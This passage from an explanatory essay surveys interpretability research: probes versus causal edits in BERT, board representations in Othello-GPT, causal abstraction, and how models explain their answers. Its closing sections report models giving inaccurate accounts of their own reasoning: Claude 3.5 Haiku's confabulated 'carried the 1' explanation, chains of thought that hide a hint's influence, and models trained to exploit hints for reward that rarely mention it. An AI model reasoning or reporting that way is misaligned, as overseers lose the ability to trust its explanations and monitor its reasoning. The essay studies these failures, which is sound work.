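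Harding points out two weaknesses in this method. First, it removes only what linear probes can read, and probes with hidden layers can sometimes still recover the property. So if the removal doesn't harm BERT's performance, BERT may still be using the remaining information in a more complicated way. Second, the method can remove too much. The directions that carry a word's part of speech may overlap with those that carry another property, and some overlap is inevitable when there are more properties than numbers in the activation. If performance drops, the cause may therefore be the loss of another property. Removing random directions is an imperfect check for this, because they are unlikely to overlap with the same properties.

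### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues altered a piece of grammatical information instead of deleting it. In the skater sentence, the relative clause "the officers love" describes the skater. The next verb is outside this clause, so it agrees with "skater". If an edit made BERT treat the verb as inside the clause, BERT should make it agree with "officers" and choose "are". This is a much more specific prediction than that performance will drop.

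To find the directions to edit, they trained linear classifiers to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The same word could appear in both groups. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", which has no relative clause. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, where they have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to pick up number agreement. They used the same repeated removal as in amnesic probing to get eight directions at right angles to each other.

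Any activation can then be written as

h = h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₈,

where h₁ to h₈ are its parts along the eight directions and h₀ is everything else. To move the verb into the clause, Ravfogel and colleagues reversed each of the eight parts that pointed towards "outside". They then multiplied all eight by 4 and left h₀ alone. The opposite edit moved the verb out of the clause. They edited one layer at a time, let BERT finish its computation, and compared only the probabilities of "is" and "are":

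probability of error = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)).

In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, the standard 12-layer BERT began with an error probability of about 8%. Moving the verb into the clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Moving it out lowered the error by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the low starting error left little room for improvement. In the sentences where BERT had given the wrong verb a higher probability, the same edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

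The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT's information about clause boundaries is partly shared across types. The larger BERT and all the smaller ones except the smallest, which has only two layers, gave similar results in some of their layers.

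This is good evidence that BERT uses information about clause boundaries to choose the verb. BERT probably uses other information too, because the probability of error was only about 22% even after the most effective edit. Either BERT has other ways to find the subject, or the eight directions did not capture all of the information about clause boundaries.

Probes detected the clause boundaries well in every layer, but in the 12-layer model the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. A researcher who relied on the probes would have concluded that all the layers were equally involved. Ravfogel and colleagues are cautious about the layers where the edits failed, since later layers might process an edited activation in ways that a linear method cannot account for.

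### Decodable but unused, and used but hard to decode

According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Marc Canby and colleagues (2025) later argued that such an intervention must be complete, meaning that it fully changes or removes the property it targets, and selective, meaning that it leaves unrelated information alone. Amnesic probing can be both incomplete and unselective.

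Researchers have also found that probes can decode information a network doesn't use and fail to decode information it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it learned to do perfectly. The network treats each patch of an image as a token and has an additional summary token that gathers information for the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens, and copied activations between images with different counts to see whether the answer changed.

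Probes could read the count from tokens in layers where those tokens did not affect the answer. In the final layers, they read it from the tokens for individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing these tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token reached 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

More surprisingly, a model may also use information that probes can barely detect. Huang and Chang ran a model on an image with two shapes, then again with one shape removed. They copied the middle-layer activation of the remaining shape's token from the first run into the second. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could read little about the count from such tokens. The token evidently carried something about the rest of the image.

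The token probably didn't carry the count itself, because in a similar test with three shapes, copying one token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. It may carry a partial result that later layers combine with others. The probes were also applied to only one token at a time, so they would have missed a count spread across several. As Yetman argues, a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent. The experiment therefore shows that a state can affect an answer about a property without carrying an accurate value for it, which is another reason to measure what information a state carries separately from whether the model uses it.

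Tiwari and colleagues told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

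They removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False":

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features, chosen by alignment with the probe and by how strongly they were active | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| The 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
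| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing more of the features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. In a stricter test, Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The gap was then smaller. Removing features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, while removing features important only to the probe changed 8.5%.

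The paper's title overstates its results. The probe direction as a whole did affect the answers, so the decodable information was causal in this case, but the probe's weights alone did not show which parts of that direction mattered. It is also unclear what the features that affected the answers represent. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of these features and tested the model on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing features that represent truth could have this effect, but so could removing features that favour the answer "True".

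### Harding's measurements and the word "waltzes"

Harding's proposal for measuring use and misrepresentation includes versions of both of Canby's requirements. In her example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this explanation requires knowing how BERT's later layers interpret the activation for "waltzes". Researchers can't find this out directly, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers.

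A probe that stands in for the later layers must be accurate, and it must read the activation in a way that those layers plausibly could. Harding sees control tasks as a way to choose such probes. The later layers presumably don't memorise a label for every word, so a probe that can do so is a bad model of them. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, an intervention should have the same effect on every plausible stand-in. In practice, researchers train several probes and check the intervention's effect on each.

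Harding then defines two interventions:

- **Ablate:** make the stand-ins less certain about the word's part of speech, while leaving their predictions about other properties roughly unchanged. If BERT's output gets worse, BERT was using the information.
- **Correct:** move the stand-ins' predictions closer to the true part of speech, again leaving other properties roughly unchanged. If BERT's output improves, the activation was misrepresenting the word.

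Suppose that a probe gives "waltzes" an 80% probability of being a verb. With invented numbers, the two interventions might have these effects:

| Activation | Noun | Verb | Uncertainty | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 2.32 bits |
| After "ablate" | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| After "correct" | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |

The uncertainty is the entropy of the probe's prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label and the prediction, which here is −log₂ of the probability of "noun". If BERT is more likely to accept the sentence after the correction, the researcher's explanation was right.

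The table also shows a complication in the test for use. Harding counts information as used on a given input only if ablating it makes the output worse. But the probe starts with the wrong label for "waltzes", so making it less certain also moves it closer to the truth. BERT's answer might then improve even though BERT was using the information. The ablation therefore gives clearer results on sentences that BERT judges correctly, and the correction gives clearer results on those it gets wrong.

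An edit that satisfies these definitions is hard to find. Harding suggests changing the activation in small steps that reduce the probe's loss for the desired label, with a penalty whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions. The penalty protects only the properties that have a probe, but probes take little compute to train, so many properties can be included, and keeping the edit small partly protects the rest. Because any real edit meets the definitions only approximately, Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

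By these standards, amnesic probing is a rough version of "ablate". The relative-clause edit came close to "correct" when Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to sentences that BERT had got wrong. They edited BERT's representation to place the verb outside the clause, which was its correct position, and the error fell by up to 16 points. This suggests that BERT had sometimes misrepresented the clause boundary. But any large disturbance might weaken a confident wrong answer, so the result is convincing only if random edits to the same sentences reduce the error less.

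### Yetman's objections

Harding's "correct" intervention helps answer Yetman's objection to the misrepresentation criterion because it can distinguish a wrong internal state from an accurate one that the system misreads, like the upside-down map. If BERT's activation marked "waltzes" as a verb, correcting it should help, but if the activation already marked the word as a noun and the mistake came later, there would be nothing to correct. An experiment can therefore show that misrepresentation explains a particular failure, even if it doesn't explain every failure.

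Yetman also objects to the criterion on the grounds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be mistaken, since nobody can know something false. But a state counts as knowledge partly because it is true, and a person could be in the same kind of state and be wrong, which is all the criterion requires.

Yetman's objection to tying representation to a task is stronger. Harding's tests establish that an activation represents a property for the task a researcher chose. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two places in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If the map represented the city only for a single journey, it would explain much less. Yetman therefore asks whether the information enables robust behaviour related to the property, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances.

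The choice of verb ("is" or "are") and of a later pronoun ("herself" or "themselves") both depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. If one edit to a model's activations changed both in the right way, the model would be using the same state for both, but if only the verb changed, the state might be specific to verbs. The relative-clause experiment tests this only partially, because its edits carried over between types of clause but the task was always to choose between "is" and "are".

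Yetman's alternative still depends partly on the task. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. This shortcut works on many common datasets but fails on one that researchers designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends partly on the task and the setting. Both philosophers must therefore say which tasks a claim about representation covers, and they disagree mainly about how wide the range should be. Widening the range also makes the claim easier to test, because the same edit must then produce the right changes in tasks that the researcher did not use to find it.

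## Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves

Board games are good for testing edits in many situations because the rules determine exactly what each edit should change. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square, which turns both white discs black. If the first disc were white, that row would no longer make the move legal.

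Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its training data did not include the rules or state which squares are next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A network trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

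### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, whichever layer they were trained on. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% when trained on the network's best layer.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a probe might recover the list of moves and work out the board by itself. As a check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. These probes were wrong about 26% of the time. Since 53% of squares are empty on average, a probe that could tell which squares were occupied and guessed their colours would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The probes on the untrained network did no better,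 which suggests that they could not work out the colours by themselves. But the trained network might have arranged the moves in a way that helped the probes without using the board.

The next experiment tested whether the network uses the board information that the probe reads to predict moves. Li and colleagues took the network's activations at the latest move and adjusted them in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different state. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers also receive information about the original board. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out, so one wrong prediction counts as two errors.

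Across 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. The edits worked even better on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the legal moves for these boards directly from its training games.

These results meet all three of Harding's criteria. They meet the misrepresentation criterion because an edit can make the activations misrepresent the actual game, and the predictions then contain matching mistakes.

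### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The same rules apply to both players, so the legality of a move depends on whose discs they are relative to that player. Earlier linear probes had looked for black and white discs, and their failure had suggested a more complicated representation. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A probe could get about the lower score by detecting which squares are occupied and guessing the colours.

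Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between labelling discs "mine" or "yours" and labelling them black or white. Black usually moves on odd turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe cannot express that either-or condition, so it fails to find colours even though the network contains the information needed to work them out. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

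The simpler description also allowed simpler edits. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Some of the network's attention components also looked only at every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

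The finding holds across several networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy for the same kind of probe, and success even with a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Local rules of thumb

An ordinary program would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT cannot do this within a single pass, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it instead computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines each such rule by a direction, a number of discs to flip and the square where the line ends.

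The first post does not rule out that the network also learned a more general algorithm. One commenter replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best solution available to this kind of network.

A network that uses local rules could still represent the board. The rules could compute the board, which later layers then use to find the legal moves. Alternatively, the rules could derive the legal moves directly from the list of moves played, without using the board.

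Nanda and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts late in the game. From about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. This remained true when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal. Few squares are empty at that stage and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut could do well. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore use quick rules in its early layers, then use the board to refine the results in later layers.

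### Tests for a coherent world model

A network that keeps track of the board should also treat different sequences of moves that lead to the same position alike. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind because accuracy on the next move can be misleading. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

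The *compression* test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The model should accept the same continuations after both, where accepting a continuation means giving every move in it a probability above 1%. The *distinction* test uses two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal on only one of them. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only on the board where they are legal. *Precision* is the share of the continuations the model accepts on only one board that are in fact legal on only that board.

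Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks. One had learned from random games and the other from games by expert players. They also had the networks play whole games in which random legal moves sometimes replaced the network's own choices:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Games with only legal moves when 10% of moves were replaced |
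|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The championship network had looked much better than this when judged by its predictions and by probes. About 95% of its top predictions were legal, and Li and colleagues' probes could read the board from it with an error rate of 9.4%. Probes can therefore decode most of a board from a network that does not track the board reliably.

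The compression score probably exaggerates the problem. Experts almost never make terrible moves, so a network that predicts experts should give many legal moves a probability below 1%, and the test counts these as rejected. A single such move in any of the 30 sampled continuations can reduce the score for a pair of lists to zero. The games with replaced moves are better evidence because they require only that the network's first choice be legal. The championship network also failed that test, perhaps because it was trained on only about 112,000 games, which rarely include the strange positions that random moves produce.

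Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. One trained on shortest routes almost always suggested a legal turn, and a probe could read the current intersection from it with 91% accuracy, but its compression score was only 0.10. When other legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a model *sound* if it chooses a valid continuation after every valid sequence that has one. A single illegal move shows that a model is not sound, so even the network trained on random games is not sound. Soundness depends only on behaviour, so a large enough lookup table could be sound.

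Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use board positions when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small number of labelled examples and tested them on other games. A network that uses board positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, without systematically giving the same label to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A network with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after learning the same tasks, so learning Othello first had not helped.

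The pretrained networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, its output often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real board. They conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move.

These results are evidence against the network having a board representation that it can use for any task. They don't contradict the editing experiments, which show what a network uses for the task it already performs. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, so a network that generalised from similar boards might show the same pattern.

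### Causal abstraction and the equality task

The Othello edits are an example of a more general test. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable and changing the matching part have the same effect on the output. If they always do, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two, then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If one location stores the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its activation with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call this swap an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the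 exact result.

A useful example is the equality task, a version of the matching task for crows and amazons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The input is four symbols, a, b, c and d, and the output is "true" if the two pairs are alike in being the same or different. A natural algorithm has three steps:

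1. Set p to true if a = b.
2. Set q to true if c = d.
3. Output "true" if p = q.

The *base* input is A, A, B, C, for which p is true and q is false, so the answer is "false". The *source* input is D, E, F, F, for which p is false and q is true, so the answer is again "false". We run the network on the base and replace its state for the first pair with the one from the source. Both p and q should now be false, so the answer should change to "true". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so the network cannot have produced it by copying the source's answer.

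One swap is not enough, because a location that stored q would give the same result. Other sources can separate the possibilities:

| Source for the base A, A, B, C | If the location stores p | If it stores q | If it stores the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F, F | true | true | false |
| D, E, F, G | true | false | true |
| D, D, F, F | false | true | true |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

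accuracy = number of swaps with the predicted answer / number of swaps tested.

A network that solves the task can score 50% on this test even if the chosen location has no effect on its output. Its answer then never changes, which matches the algorithm's prediction whenever p is the same in the base and the source. This happens half of the time if p is true in half of the inputs.

The method also works on less artificial tasks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two networks that judged how pairs of complicated sentences were logically related. A version of BERT, which was right 88% of the time, partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network, which was right 46% of the time, showed no such match.

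### Patching a direction instead of a unit

Finding where a variable is stored is usually the hardest part. In a network built by hand, a variable can have its own units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one in which two units compute a − b and b − a, with negative results set to zero. The two units have equal values only when a and b are the same.

Trained networks tend to spread variables over many units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work found no set of units that matched p in a network trained on the equality task. The researchers found a match only after they rotated the activations, that is, described them along a new set of axes.

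A small invented example shows why this helps. Two units store p + q and p − q, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Their values are 0 and 2 on the base input A, A, B, C, and 0 and −2 on the source D, E, F, F. Copying the first unit from the source would change nothing, and copying the second would change both p and q. But p is half the sum of the two units, so a researcher can replace p with its source value and leave q unchanged. The units then hold −2 and 0, which correctly represent p and q as both false.

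The first unit was 0 in both runs and is now −2. Patching along a direction can therefore put a network into a state that neither run produced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can mislead researchers by activating a dormant pathway. Consider a network that receives a number x and has three units:

- u₁ = x, but nothing reads this unit.
- u₂ = 0 on every input, although it would affect the output if it changed.
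- u₃ = x, which produces the normal output.

The output is 2u₂ + u₃, which always equals x. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch the direction that combines u₁ and u₂ equally, using a source with x = 5, the sum u₁ + u₂ must rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patched direction normally carried x to the output, although the network normally uses only u₃.

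Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of such an "illusion" was too broad, because it also covered explanations researchers would want to accept. They attributed the illusions reported in real language models to how the patches were trained and evaluated. Their reply concerns how common the problem is in practice, and the example still shows that a successful patch does not prove that the network normally uses the patched direction.

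The risk of activating a dormant pathway is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction produces the predicted output, because that search can favour such pathways. The Othello directions came from probes trained only to read the board, so it would be surprising if they activated dormant pathways that had the right effect on legal moves across many squares.

### When any network can match any algorithm

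Researchers can use a rotation to map a network's activations onto an algorithm's variables, but they could also allow much more complicated mappings. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if there is no limit on the mapping, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. This result relies on the modest assumptions that the network is large enough and that its layers preserve nearly all the information they receive.

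The equality task shows how this can happen. Suppose that an early layer stores the four symbols without comparing any of them. A complicated mapping could compare a and b itself and label the result p. To change p from true to false, it could rewrite A, A, B, C as A, D, B, C. The rest of the network would then process this new input and answer "true", as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy would be perfect even if the network never computed p, because the mapping would have computed it, as a powerful probe can.

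Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Sutter and colleagues could not learn some of these mappings, even with multi-layered networks. But in other experiments, Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy on language models that had random weights and could not solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow every mapping, a match shows almost nothing about the network, but if they allow only linear mappings, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly.

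### Which mappings to allow

The usual answer is to allow only linear mappings, including rotations. One reason is that later layers can easily read information stored in this form. Another is that researchers have found linear representations for many tasks, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a variable with a causal role non-linearly. But a rule that allowed only linear mappings would miss the representation they describe in small networks trained to repeat sequences, which use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the symbol's position.

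Whether a representation is linear also depends on how researchers describe the property. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The unit is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, the Othello network's representation of the board seemed non-linear until researchers changed the labels.

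Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm if any suitable mapping exists, however complicated, but they deny that every such mapping explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a network solves the equality task for shapes and faces, the state that stands for "same" should also work when the input contains arrows. This requirement excludes mappings that fit only the examples used to find them, but it doesn't exclude the mapping that compares a and b itself, because that mapping would work just as well for arrows.

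Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose conditions that deal with this case. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified description of the world from its activations. They add three conditions to exclude trivial examples:

- **Learned:** no equally simple function can recover the same description from the input.
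- **Emergent:** no equally simple function can recover it from the output.
- **Causal:** the description determines at least some aspect of the output, so that changing it has predictable effects.

The mapping that compares a and b fails the first condition because it would work equally well on the four input symbols. If researchers allow more complicated mappings, they must also allow equally complicated functions of the input, which makes the condition harder to meet.

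Square occupancy in Othello-GPT also fails the first condition. A square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its name appears in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can compute occupancy. Disc ownership is harder to compute because each move can flip several discs, and no linear function of the moves can do it in general. The legal moves do not reveal the owner of every disc either, since different boards can have the same legal moves. A linear function of the activations can identify the owners, and editing the activations changes the predicted moves as the rules require. In the network trained on random games, disc ownership therefore meets all three conditions to a close approximation.

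## The reasons models give for a sum or a multiple-choice answer

Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so researchers can't ask it how it chose one. They can ask a language model to explain its answer, then compare the explanation with what the network did. One such comparison used a simple addition problem.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". They used the substitute to trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

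Given 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "about 92". The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to a feature for "ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by almost five and still give the right answer.

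Because the substitute only approximates the model, Anthropic's researchers also tested these paths in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the last-digit path failed but the size estimate remained, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The answer 98 looks like the correct tens digit combined with the last digit of 9 + 9, but that explanation may be too simple, because it predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

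The feature for 6 and 9 also works in texts without a plus sign. When a citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. One internal state thus supports the right behaviour in quite different tasks, which is the robustness that Yetman requires of a representation.

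### "Carried the 1"

After the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the trace contains no carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size. The tracing method could have missed a carrying step, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces cover a small part of what the model does. Even if it did, the explanation would be incomplete, because the interventions show that the answer also depends on the estimate.

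The model gets the sum right but misreports its method because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the network until it predicted correct sums, and kept whatever circuit worked, even if no one had ever described that method. The model learned to explain addition from text by people who add by carrying the one. A system that had never added anything could give the same explanation, since the conversation already contains the sum and its answer. The explanation is therefore a *confabulation*, a plausible account of one's own states or reasons that is not derived from them. To test grounding directly, researchers could change how the network reaches 95 while keeping the text the same, and check whether the explanation changes.

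### How people explain their choices

People do something similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

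An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same paper, suggests where people's reasons come from. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors. The file might describe the applicant as attractive, give her superb academic credentials, say she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mention a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Because different readers got different combinations, the experimenters could calculate how much each factor affected readers' judgements of her.

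The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then estimated how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Onlookers who had not seen the file estimated how such details would influence them. The correlations were as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and onlookers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
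|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about what affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the onlookers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice mostly work out which causes would be plausible, so they propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's. Song and colleagues held language models to much the same standard when they tested for privileged access.

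These correlations rest on group averages for only five details, so they would not show whether an individual reader had correctly noticed that the coffee put her off. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might explain a decision more accurately if interrupted while making it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what the shoppers were introspecting. For instance, a shopper could be right that one pair seemed better made without knowing that its position made it seem so.

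### Hints in multiple-choice questions

The shoppers and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave their reasons afterwards, but many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*, or CoT, and it is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written text, and as unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses the text.

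The usual test resembles the stockings experiment, in that a researcher introduces a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open models as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
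4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they biased models with an expert's supposed opinion, or with example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the reasoning stays roughly the same while the answer changes, the reasoning alone cannot have determined the answer.

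Models trained to reason at length more often acknowledged that a cue had influenced their answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. Later that year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

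Young's results varied widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered too, and so did the method of judging. Young's main judge was another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The alternative was a keyword search, with a panel of three models for the cases in which the search found nothing:

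| What the hint says | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
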